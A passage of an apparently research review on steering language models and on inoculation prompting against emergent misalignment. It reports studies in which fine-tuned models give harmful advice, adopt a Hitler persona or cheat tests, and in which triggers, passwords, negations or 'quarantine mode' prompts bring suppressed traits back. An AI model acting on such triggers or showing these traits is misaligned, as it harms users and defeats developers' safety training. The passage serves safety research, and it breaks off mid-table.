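h + α · λ(h) · v

where λ(h) is a small learned function that sets the strength at each token. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personality traits. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only a few early tokens, sometimes just one, often keeps much of the control and does less damage to the model's other abilities. Much of the gap between vectors and prompts may therefore come from how developers apply the vectors, not from the lack of words.

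### Adding several vectors

A user who wants two attributes can add their vectors. Styles combined this way can interfere with each other, as they can when requested together in a prompt, but with vectors part of the cause can be measured by the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was −0.45 for the concise and expert tones and 0.46 for the casual and empathetic tones.

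If a developer adds two vectors of length one, each at a strength of 1, the hidden state moves along each vector by 1 plus the cosine between them. For "concise" and "expert", it moves only 0.55 along each vector, compared with 1.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". The vectors for personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 in the same layer, so adding them at equal strengths would move the hidden state by different amounts.

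Ghasemi and colleagues measured the combined effect as the geometric mean of the changes in the target traits, on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted it as negative unless every trait improved. For traits such as humour, empathy and deception, the combined effect of summed vectors was 2.30 points with one trait, 0.49 with two and 0.11 with three.

The paper's own method, ORBIT, rotates the hidden state towards a joint target instead of adding vectors, and it skips tokens whose hidden state already points the right way. Its gain still shrank with each added trait, from 4.36 points to 2.32 and then 0.99, so the geometry of the vectors is only part of the problem. Some of the traits, such as evil and empathy, are also hard to express in the same answer. The main comparison didn't include prompts.

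### Steering with a written target

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced separate vectors with one network that takes a written description of the target. They collected about 270,000 examples from datasets with very different kinds of labels, including HelpSteer ratings and lists of formatting rules, and turned every label into text. A trait became a command such as "Be evil", and several rules became one longer description.

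The network learns to turn random noise into hidden states that fit a description. For each example, the team mixes a real hidden state a with noise n:

(1 − t) · n + t · a

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture and the description, and learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the real state. To steer a model, the system takes its current hidden state and runs the process part of the way back towards noise, under a description of the current behaviour. It then runs the process forwards again under the description the user wants. Going further back allows a larger change.

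On Qwen2.5-7B, this single network scored 0.68 on ten AxBench concepts, compared with 0.60 for LoReFT, which needed separate training for each concept. On Llama 3.2 1B, LoReFT scored higher, 0.42 to 0.36. Shi and colleagues also used the network on prompts that already listed several rules. With up to ten rules, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that obeyed all the rules a program could check rose from 10.4% to 13.1%. With up to five rules, the share stayed at 21.5%.

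A written interface should allow steering towards a target that was missing from training, but none of these tests clearly involves such a target. The researchers designed the training data to cover every family of attributes in the benchmarks, and they don't report excluding the ten AxBench concepts. The truthfulness test used new questions, but truthfulness was one of the behaviours in the training data. The researchers also didn't test reworded descriptions or compare the text with the original numeric ratings.

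The system still needs a number as well as a description. The number, called the guidance scale, sets how strongly the description affects the result. The team tuned it for each model and benchmark, searching between 50 and 70 for AxBench and between 5 and 30 for the other steering tests, so a user couldn't rely on one value to have the same effect everywhere.

### Instructions compressed into tokens

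Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, kept the control signal in the input but replaced each instruction with a learned token. They trained each token to reproduce the effect of a particular instruction, which makes this one of the closest comparisons between tokens and sentences. A program can check all 15 behaviours they used, such as answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words, writing in lower case or using four sentences.

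Training has two stages, and the language model's own parameters don't change in either.

1. Each behaviour gets its own token, which starts at the average embedding of the words in the instruction. The model reads a question once with the instruction, in one of ten wordings, and once with the token. Training adjusts the token so that both versions give similar probabilities for each word of an answer.
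2. The behaviour tokens then stay fixed, and the team puts a new composition token between two of them. Training adjusts only this token, so that the model responds as it would to both instructions.

In the first stage, training reduces

KL( p(y | x, instruction) ‖ p(y | x, token) )

where x is the question, y is the answer and KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero only when they are identical. The second stage uses the same measure with two instructions on one side and three tokens on the other. It adds a penalty when the composition token points in the same or the opposite direction to a behaviour token. Because the behaviour tokens can't change in this stage, the composition token has to learn something that works for many pairs.

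The second stage used pairs drawn from 11 behaviours and left out four others: German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences. These four already had their own tokens from the first stage, so the test was whether the composition token would work with trained behaviour tokens it had never appeared beside. The main version of the training also used no combinations of three behaviours. Radevski and colleagues tested every combination on 1,000 new questions, with the tokens in every order. The table shows the share of answers from Qwen3-8B that satisfied every request.

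| Control signal | Two familiar behaviours | Two, with a held-out one | Three familiar behaviours | Three, with a held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens only | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour and composition tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| All tokens and written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
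| Merged LoRA additions, one per behaviour | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| LM-Steer, an earlier steering method | 18.1% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

With the composition token, learned tokens matched instructions on familiar behaviours and beat them by about five points on combinations that included a held-out behaviour. Without the composition token, they did much worse than instructions. Ghasemi and colleagues describe such methods as tied to a fixed set of attributes. These results show that a new behaviour needs its own token, but the composition token can stay the same.

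Scores are lower on the four held-out behaviours mostly because those behaviours are harder, not because of a failure to generalise. The written instructions had no training in this experiment, so no behaviour was held out for them, yet their score on pairs also fell by 19 points. Even when the prompt asked for only one behaviour, instructions worked 94.8% of the time for the other 11 behaviours and 81.6% for these four.

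The tokens also had an advantage over the written instructions, because only the tokens were trained. Each behaviour token was trained on 50,000 examples with answers written by a larger model, and the composition token was then trained on pairs of behaviours. A fairer test would put similar effort into finding the best wording for each instruction and for joining two of them.

The lead of tokens over instructions also depended on the model. On combinations of three behaviours that included a held-out one, tokens were 5 to 7 points ahead on three Qwen models and 3 points ahead on SmolLM3-3B. On two Llama models and OLMo-7B, tokens ranged from level with instructions to 2.5 points behind.

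Using tokens and instructions together was more reliable. On combinations with a held-out behaviour, using both beat instructions alone on all seven models, and it raised Llama 8B's score on three behaviours from 40.2% to 52.9%. Radevski and colleagues conclude that the two formats complement each other. However, using both means making each request twice, and they didn't test whether repeating the written instruction would help as much.

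### What the composition token learned

The order of the behaviours mattered, so the composition token did not simply mean "and". For three behaviours on Qwen3-8B, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 25.5 points with tokens and 18.1 points with instructions. The paper elsewhere gives 21.2 and 15.1 for the same model, but order mattered more for tokens in both cases.

Other results suggest that the token did learn a fairly general operation. For Qwen3-14B, adding combinations of three behaviours to the training lowered accuracy on combinations of three that included a held-out behaviour, from 68.0% to 63.9%. Training on pairs was enough, and the extra combinations may have made the token fit the behaviours seen in training too closely.

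The team also varied the composition token's starting point on Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy on pairs.

| Starting point | Penalty used? | Familiar behaviours | With a held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | 94.5% | 66.9% |
| Zero | Yes | 93.7% | 69.1% |
| The word "and" | No | 94.2% | 55.2% |
| The word "and" | Yes | 94.2% | 70.8% |
| Average of the behaviour tokens | No | 94.3% | 58.4% |
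| Average of the behaviour tokens | Yes | 93.5% | 64.4% |

These differences barely appeared on familiar pairs. Starting from an English word with the right meaning produced both the best and the worst result on held-out behaviours, so prior meaning didn't guarantee better generalisation and mattered less than the penalty.

The experiment didn't test new attribute values or new wordings. Every behaviour had its own trained token, and the test instructions came from the same ten wordings as the training instructions. All the behaviours were also easy to check, and a style that is harder to check, such as politeness, might combine differently.

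### Translating a learned word into English

Each token in that experiment imitates an instruction, so its meaning is already known. Hewitt and colleagues instead trained new words only on examples of the desired answers, using requests such as "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. They then asked the model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, what each word meant.

Some of Gemma's descriptions were close. It described the word for incorrect answers as referring to incomplete or incoherent ones, which it compared to "a digital shrug". Other descriptions were partly invented. Gemma described the word for one-sentence answers as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and so suggested "lack" as a synonym. The synonym also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where asking for "a lack answer" cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

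To test the translations, the researchers replaced each new word with either one of Gemma's synonyms or a longer description. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the description after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word. The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its usual answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the gap between them. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

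| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Replacing a learned word therefore often works with a long description but rarely with a single English word. Even apt synonyms for the long-answer word did little, with "lengthy" closing only 13% of the gap and "detailed" making answers slightly shorter. Some of the synonyms Gemma suggested seem to reflect the embedding that the new word started from. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

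Similar scores don't always mean similar behaviour either. The training examples for incorrect answers contained factual errors and other flaws, while the long description specified random characters, misspellings and unfinished sentences. Both produce wrong answers, but a user would notice the difference. Some of the Gemma replies given to Gemini also contained the trained behaviour, so a good description doesn't prove that Gemma could explain the word itself.

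For five AxBench concepts, the new words already had written equivalents, because Gemma wrote the training responses when prompted with a written description of the concept. The new words scored 1.79 on average on new questions, and the written descriptions scored 1.82 on the training questions, so a learned signal in the input can score nearly as well as a written one.

Users can still reword the sentence around a new word. Words trained in a single sentence closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, 75% in other sentences, and 52% when a prompt asked for two of them at once. After training with more varied sentences, the figures were 94%, 96% and 76%. This resembles the benefit of varied commands for GPT-2, but the second set of words also trained for about ten times as many steps, and its training sentences included one of the test sentences. A version that limited the size of the embeddings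 reached 105% in other sentences but only 54% with two words, so words that worked well in new sentences didn't necessarily combine well.

Learned words may be most useful for properties that are hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained one for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt, but they didn't test a written description. Africa and Holmes use new words to isolate unwanted traits. They train the model to write the word as well as read it, using questions about the trait instead of a single kind of request.

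## Describing an unwanted trait or marking it with a meaningless string

The control signals discussed so far select behaviour that someone wants. In inoculation prompting, the developer uses the signal only during fine-tuning, to request behaviour they want to get rid of.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* using school mathematics problems. They rewrote the answers in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used Spanish and capitals even for unrelated questions. When they put "You always speak in Spanish." in the system prompt of every training example and left it out during testing, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they used "You always capitalize your responses." instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

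The training data contained no capitalised English and no Spanish in ordinary letters, so the model had separated two traits that always occurred together. How well it separated them depended on the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 35% of its answers in capitalised English under "You are a helpful assistant." and 75% when the prompt also asked it to be concise. After inoculation against capitals, it gave at least 96% of its answers in Spanish in ordinary letters under both prompts.

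Describing an unwanted trait or marking it with a meaningless string is conditional training with the control signal c removed at deployment. Training raises p(y | x, c), but the training examples don't determine how the model should answer without c. The method works only if the wanted trait carries over to prompts without c and the unwanted trait doesn't. When the unwanted trait appears without its signal, this is called leakage.

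### Four prompts for insecure code

A more serious use of the method is against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

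Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with one of four system prompts, then removed the prompt and asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

| Content of the training prompt | Describes the trait? | Reduced emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | In general terms | Yes |
| The model writes code that often has a subtle error, and is helpful and harmless otherwise | Specifically | Yes |
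| The model writes code, which users often request, and is helpful and harmless otherwise | No | No |
| A string of symbols around the word "TRIGGER" | No | No |

The two prompts about code make the cleanest comparison because they have the same opening and closing sentences, and only one mentions errors. The difference in their results is good evidence that the content of the prompt matters. The string's failure is weaker evidence about format, because the researchers tested only one string and it was much shorter than either prompt about code.

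The exact words of a description also mattered. "You are malicious." almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil." did much less.

A description also has to fit the pattern in the data. In another test, the trigger string appeared in users' messages, and the model's code was insecure only when the string was present. Here, calling the model malicious and evil was a much less effective inoculation. The prompts that worked stated that the behaviour depended on the string or on "an unusual token". One of these mentioned unusual behaviour but not malice.

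Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found similar results on other tasks. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data where reviews that mentioned ambience always had higher ratings. Telling the model to rate such reviews higher kept it from learning most of this false connection. Similar instructions about food or shoe size were much less effective. In another task, the training answers to programming problems cheated by passing only the visible test. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, again did much worse than instructions to cheat.

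### How a description could limit what a model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that a description makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. A single token illustrates the size of this effect. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the correct token is a Spanish word, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% under "You always speak in Spanish." The push is then proportional to 0.999 under the ordinary prompt and 0.1 under the description, which is about ten times smaller.

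- Under the ordinary prompt, the push is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999.
- Under the inoculation prompt, the push is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The prompt reduces the push towards Spanish by a factor of ten. Capital letters are about equally surprising under both prompts, so the model still learns to use them.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this explanation. Inoculation prompts made text with the unwanted trait easier for the model to predict and brought the training push along the trait's direction in the hidden states close to zero. Manipulating this push affected whether the model acquired the trait, but Grant and colleagues regard the push as only part of the explanation.

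If inoculation works by making the trait less surprising, the best prompts should be those that elicit the trait most strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation strength and inoculation effectiveness in four cases. They included neutral and unrelated prompts in the calculation, so some of the correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. In a fifth case, none of the prompts made the model cheat on programming problems before training, yet training with them still reduced cheating. That model had no instruction tuning, and a prompt may have changed its predicted probabilities without changing its answers.

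An accurate description may not stop a model from learning a trait that no prompt can bring out. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that refused requests for hate speech. They fine-tuned it on hate speech under a prompt that asked for it, but the model still learned the trait. Inoculation prompting also failed with a cipher that the model couldn't yet write. One would expect these failures if a description works by making the training answers more likely.

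### Giving "Alice" and "Bob" a meaning

Tan and colleagues then tested whether arbitrary names could work as inoculation prompts once the model had learned a meaning for them. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals under "You are Alice.", in Spanish under "You are Bob." and in ordinary English under "You are a helpful assistant." They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals, with one of the two names in every prompt.

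If the names now work like descriptions, "You are Bob." should prevent the model from learning Spanish in general but let it learn capitals, and "You are Alice." should do the reverse. The researchers tested this under a neutral prompt, using questions with one-word answers. For example, they measured how likely the model was to answer "WATER" or "Agua" when asked for the common word for H2O.

Both names had an effect in the expected direction. The prompt "You are Bob." worked about as well as a direct statement that the model speaks Spanish, while "You are Alice." was weaker than a direct statement about capitals. With the Alice prompt, the average log-probability of ordinary Spanish answers leveled off at about −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%.

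The names had no connection with capitals or Spanish before the experiment, and both went through the same two stages of training. The difference between their effects must therefore come mainly from what the model had learned about each name. Once a model has learned what a name means, the name can work like a description in ordinary language, though not always as reliably.

In another version, the model first learned that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish. The researchers then trained it on German answers under one of three prompts and tested which language it used when answering as Bob.

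| Prompt with the German answers | Did it first learn the names? | Language as Bob |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Yes | German |
| "You always speak German." | Yes | Spanish |
| "You are Alice." | Yes | Spanish |
| "You are Alice." | No | German |

The last two rows suggest that "You are Alice." prevented German from spreading only because the model already associated Alice with German. But the first stage also taught the model that a change of name can mean a change of language, which could have helped it keep Alice and Bob apart. The experiment with capitals is better evidence for the role of meaning, because the model had learned both names in every condition.

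These results also change how to interpret the trigger string's failure. The model had not been trained to link that string to insecure code, so the test compared signals that had a relevant prior meaning with one that didn't, rather than words with symbols. Africa and Holmes accordingly train their new token before using it for inoculation.

### The effect of any fixed prompt

A trait may also disappear at test time simply because a prompt that was always present in training is now missing. If every training example has the same prompt, the model may learn to show any trait only when that prompt is present, including traits the prompt doesn't describe. Riché and colleagues discuss this objection, which two of them had raised in earlier work.

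The two researchers tested this in seven set-ups, including several from the original papers. They put unrelated text in the training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or a statement that the model was a perfume designer. This reduced at least some traits in five of the seven. Even replacing one ordinary assistant prompt with another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment. But unrelated prompts made Spanish and capitals spread more.

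The researchers also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which should keep the meaning but weaken any dependence on exact wording. In one set-up, the training answers were in French and playful, and they wanted to keep only the French. A fixed prompt that asked for playfulness suppressed both traits. Using rewordings restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly.

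In most other set-ups, the rewordings brought back the unwanted trait as well, and for insecure code they removed the benefit entirely. This suggests that the fixed wording caused part of the original effect. The size of that part is unclear, because varied wording may also make it harder for the model to associate the unwanted trait with the prompt. The models were also weaker than GPT-4.1, and each condition had only one training run. The two researchers concluded that unrelated conditioning explains part of the published results, but that when inoculation works well, it works mainly through the trait it describes.

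Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found a much stronger effect from an irrelevant instruction. Saxena trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice. Every training request asked the model to put its answer between start and end tags, and every answer did. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of test questions that included this instruction, about the same as after ordinary training on the harmful advice, and to 0.0% to 1.0% of questions without it. An instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck" also confined the misalignment almost completely to questions that included it.

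These instructions contain no description of harm, so they seem to contradict the result for Tan and colleagues' trigger string. The results may differ because these instructions changed the answers as well as the prompts. A model that has to write tags or a sentence about a duck can't easily ignore the instruction, whereas it can write insecure code without using the trigger string. The models and training data also differed. Saxena's results varied by subject, and with risky financial advice, 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

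Saxena also reworded the instruction about tags, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers in one model from 21.8% to 10.0–11.2%. Variants of the duck sentence, such as "it quacks like a duck", produced rates of 15.0% to 23.8%. Saxena takes these results as evidence that the model responded to meaning. But every rewording kept either "start" and "end" or "duck", so the model may have responded to those words instead.

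### Opposite statements that bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues found that a prompt with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt sometimes still brings out the trait. They inoculated a model against emergent misalignment from insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil, but the prompt "You write secure code." still made it misaligned. This suggests that the model hadn't learned the meaning of the whole inoculation prompt.

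Dubiński and colleagues studied this more closely with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity when asked to answer in a particular format. The dataset contains 90 personal questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name.

The team then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt at test time, but did so almost every time with the inoculation prompt. The trigger rate is how often an unwanted trait appears when a user types its label or a close variant. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered the identity in 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. "Never adopt any unexpected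 characters", the opposite of the training prompt, also triggered it.

A different inoculation prompt had a much narrower effect. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. All the models trained with it stopped calling themselves Hitler, and the identity returned only with very similar prompts. Which prompts bring a trait back can therefore depend heavily on how the inoculation prompt describes it. The second prompt was more specific and closer to the content of the data, but with only two prompts to compare, it isn't clear what made it better.

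Riché and colleagues found the same problem in three other set-ups. After inoculation, models became misaligned when given the prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant.", prompts with the same structure, such as "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant.", or remarks about good and evil as concepts. T0++ similarly performed well with misleading task instructions. In both cases, the model gave the usual response to a prompt with a different meaning.

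The source of the training answers can also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned under the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under that prompt, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer caused any misalignment. This fits the explanation based on surprise, because a model's own answers are mostly what it already expects. However, a similar change made no clear difference for Qwen3-32B.

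In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts bring a trait back. They compared each test prompt with the inoculated training context in two ways, by the meaning of the text according to a separate embedding model and by the fine-tuned model's hidden states just before it answered. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with how often the trait returned.

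| Trait and model | Similarity of text | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.19 | 0.92 |

Text similarity probably did so badly for capitals because the test included instructions not to use them, which resemble the inoculation prompt but have the opposite meaning. If so, the models handled negation better for capitals than for misalignment. The high correlations for hidden states don't explain why a prompt acts as a trigger, because a model's hidden states just before it answers may already reflect what it is about to write. The similarity could therefore be a sign of the returning trait rather than its cause.

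### How much depends on meaning

Riché and colleagues' own method is a useful control because it replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights that contains no words. They first train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait. They then keep it attached while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and remove it before deployment. They also tried replacing the first adapter with random weights of the same size and with an adapter trained on an unrelated trait.

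Across nine set-ups, random weights made almost no difference compared with ordinary training. The adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both wanted and unwanted traits to some extent, which fits the objection about fixed prompts. The adapter for the unwanted trait suppressed that trait significantly more. Part of the benefit can therefore come from any consistent change that is removed after training, but the strongest suppression depends on content that matches the unwanted trait, even if that content isn't in words.

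When a training prompt describes the unwanted trait in words, single words may matter more than the meaning of the sentence. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This passed on the preference, raising the share of answers that named the owl as a favourite animal from 10% to 25%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" mattered more than the attitude expressed, much as "malicious" worked better than "evil" for insecure code.

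Training can teach a model to take more of the sentence into account. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which 5% of the examples had the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They put these clean examples under varied prompts, including unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt, and kept the inoculation prompt for the rest. They also repeated the clean examples to make them a quarter of the training.

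Leakage fell in all six set-ups, even under kinds of prompt that the training hadn't included, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Inoculating every example, with the same repetition, worked less well, so varying the prompts helped independently of the repetition. Varied commands had also helped GPT-2 rely on the words that named an attribute. The models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt explicitly asked for it, and any user could write such a request because the inoculation prompt was in plain English.

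## English labels and new tokens as boundaries around unwanted behaviour

A model that writes a "mildly positive" review on request is more useful if it also understands "fairly favourable". In inoculation prompting, this flexibility is a weakness, because the training label fails to confine the unwanted trait if a paraphrase or a related word brings it back.

Users can't type a new token once the developer removes it from the vocabulary. But a token without meaning may not confine the trait, as with the trigger string that failed to protect GPT-4.1 from the effects of insecure code. Three papers from autumn 2026 try different ways around this. One teaches the token's meaning through documents, one attaches a password to an English label, and one trains the token on examples and uses it alone.

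### A quarantine token taught through documents

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a model the meaning of a new "quarantine token" during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They generated documents in which AI systems give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users in a mode named by the token but behave well outside it. Commentary in the documents explains that researchers use the mode to study unsafe behaviour. The instructions for writing the documents banned the ordinary word "quarantine".

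The main experiment used the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters:

1. The team trained it on 300 million tokens of these documents and as much ordinary pretraining text.
2. They fine-tuned it on 200,000 general conversations that didn't mention the token.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations with harmful financial, medical or sports advice, under system prompts that put the model in the token's mode.
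4. They tested it without the token.

They repeated the last two steps with the harmful answers in German, capitals, Shakespearean English or verse, to see whether a harmless property would still carry over.

The misalignment rate fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on new questions like those in training, and from 0.41 to 0.17 on six tests of broader misalignment. The comparison model had the same system prompts in the third step, but it hadn't been trained on the documents, and the token's name was split into several ordinary tokens. The name alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The writing styles still carried over, although capitals and verse did so less than with ordinary inoculation prompting.

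The content of the documents explains only part of the effect. Three control sets described a token that made an AI talk about baking, talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or behave no differently. These documents still lowered misalignment by about 9 points on questions like those in training and 13 points on the broader tests, compared with 28 and 24 points in the main result. Simply learning that a special context exists may lead a model to limit some behaviour to that context.

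Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 wordings of a request for harmful advice, did better than the token on questions like those in training and about equally well on the broader tests. It also needed no midtraining. The token did better in reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice. Misalignment stayed low outside the token's mode in every run, whereas it spread in at least one run with inoculation prompting. When the reward also covered following instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

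The method also depended on settings tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but hardly changed harmful advice, and documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, the rate of harmful advice was 0.26 with 300 million tokens of documents and 0.38 with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many examples of bad behaviour may eventually outweigh the statement that they belong to a special mode.

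### English words that reopen the quarantine

The team then tested the model under English prompts that didn't contain the token.

| System prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| You are an AI assistant. | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode. | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| You are an AI assistant in simulation mode. | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode. | 0.51 | 0.37 |

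Harmful advice was as common with "quarantine mode" as in the comparison model. Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so they aren't requests for harm in themselves.

The token's learned meaning may be one cause, since the documents describe a controlled setting for research, and "sandbox" and "simulation" are ordinary names for such a setting. The English around the token may be another, since training prompts put the token inside sentences such as "Currently in a … environment, you are an AI assistant", and all three cues have a similar form. The experiment can't separate these causes because it had no cue with an unrelated word, such as "standard mode". The cues differed from one another, which suggests that the particular word matters, but all of them differed more from the default prompt than from one another.

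After reinforcement learning, replacing the token with English synonyms or negating the prompt often brought misalignment back too. The strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

### A password attached to an English label

Dymkiewicz and colleagues keep the English label but try to limit when it works. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, puts clean examples under varied prompts, but users can still type the label. Adding clean answers under the label weakened its effect roughly in proportion to their share, so models still showed the trait to a substantial degree even when half the answers were clean.

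Adding a password to the label worked better. The team used the phrase "only when dziew is present", where "dziew" is a rare word fragment that was already a single token in the models' vocabulary. All examples with the unwanted trait had this password. Some clean examples had the same label with a wrong password or none, so the model had to use the password to predict which kind of answer would follow.

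The table shows how often three models gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on harmful advice.

| System prompt at test time | Financial advice | Sports advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and correct password | 76.8% | 49.6% | 71.0% |
| Label without a password | 13.6% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Label and the most effective wrong or altered password | 16.4% | 3.6% | 11.9% |
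| Helpful-assistant prompt and correct password | 15.6% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| Label alone, after the same training without passwords | 66.6% | 25.9% | 58.6% |

The trait depended heavily, but not completely, on the combination of label and password. The medical model was noticeably more misaligned when the password appeared in an otherwise helpful prompt. In a test of sycophancy, the model scored 75.1 out of 100 with both the label and the password, 22.5 with the label alone, and 45.7 with the password in a helpful prompt.

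A fragment with no obvious connection to harmful advice could control the trait because the English label already described that trait. The fragment only had to indicate whether the description applied, and the model learned this directly from the examples with wrong passwords. Tan and colleagues' trigger string had no description beside it and no such contrasting examples.

Users can still type "dziew", so the developer would have to remove it from their requests. In a replication on newer models, Africa and Holmes found that altered spellings and wrong passwords could also bring the trait back, and that a filter for spelling variants didn't solve the problem. Dymkiewicz and colleagues had found that an altered spelling had a marked effect only on sycophancy. The boundary may therefore depend on how each model represents similar strings.

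A token that users can't type would make such a filter unnecessary. In a pilot, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the fragment "dziew" with a reserved token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The unwanted trait was a poetic style. It scored 74.4 out of 100 with the label and the token, at most 17.3 with the label but not the token, and 20.0 with the token under a helpful-assistant prompt. The corresponding scores with "dziew" were 70.2, 15.7 and 29.9. The reserved token did about as well as the fragment, but the pilot covered only one task and one training run.

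### A trained token as the whole prompt

Africa and Holmes remove English from the label entirely. Their method, neologism inoculation prompting, has three steps:

1. **Train the token.** The model's own weights stay frozen, and only the new token's input and output embeddings change. The training data come from about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without it. The model learns to name the trait with the token, recognise it, compare two answers for it, and produce an answer when a request includes the token.
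2. **Fine-tune the model.** The token is the entire system prompt for every example with the unwanted trait. Its embeddings no longer change. Clean examples under varied prompts make up the other half of the training, as in the stratified method.
3. **Remove the token.** The developer deletes its embeddings before deployment, so anything a user types becomes ordinary tokens.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In one task, the training answers combined reckless advice about extreme sports with some history of the sport, which the researchers wanted to keep. The trigger rate here is the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions under the English label and four close variants.

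| Training | Trigger rate, Qwen | Trigger rate, Gemma | Trigger rate, OLMo | History kept, Qwen | History kept, Gemma | History kept, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 38.7% | 1.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
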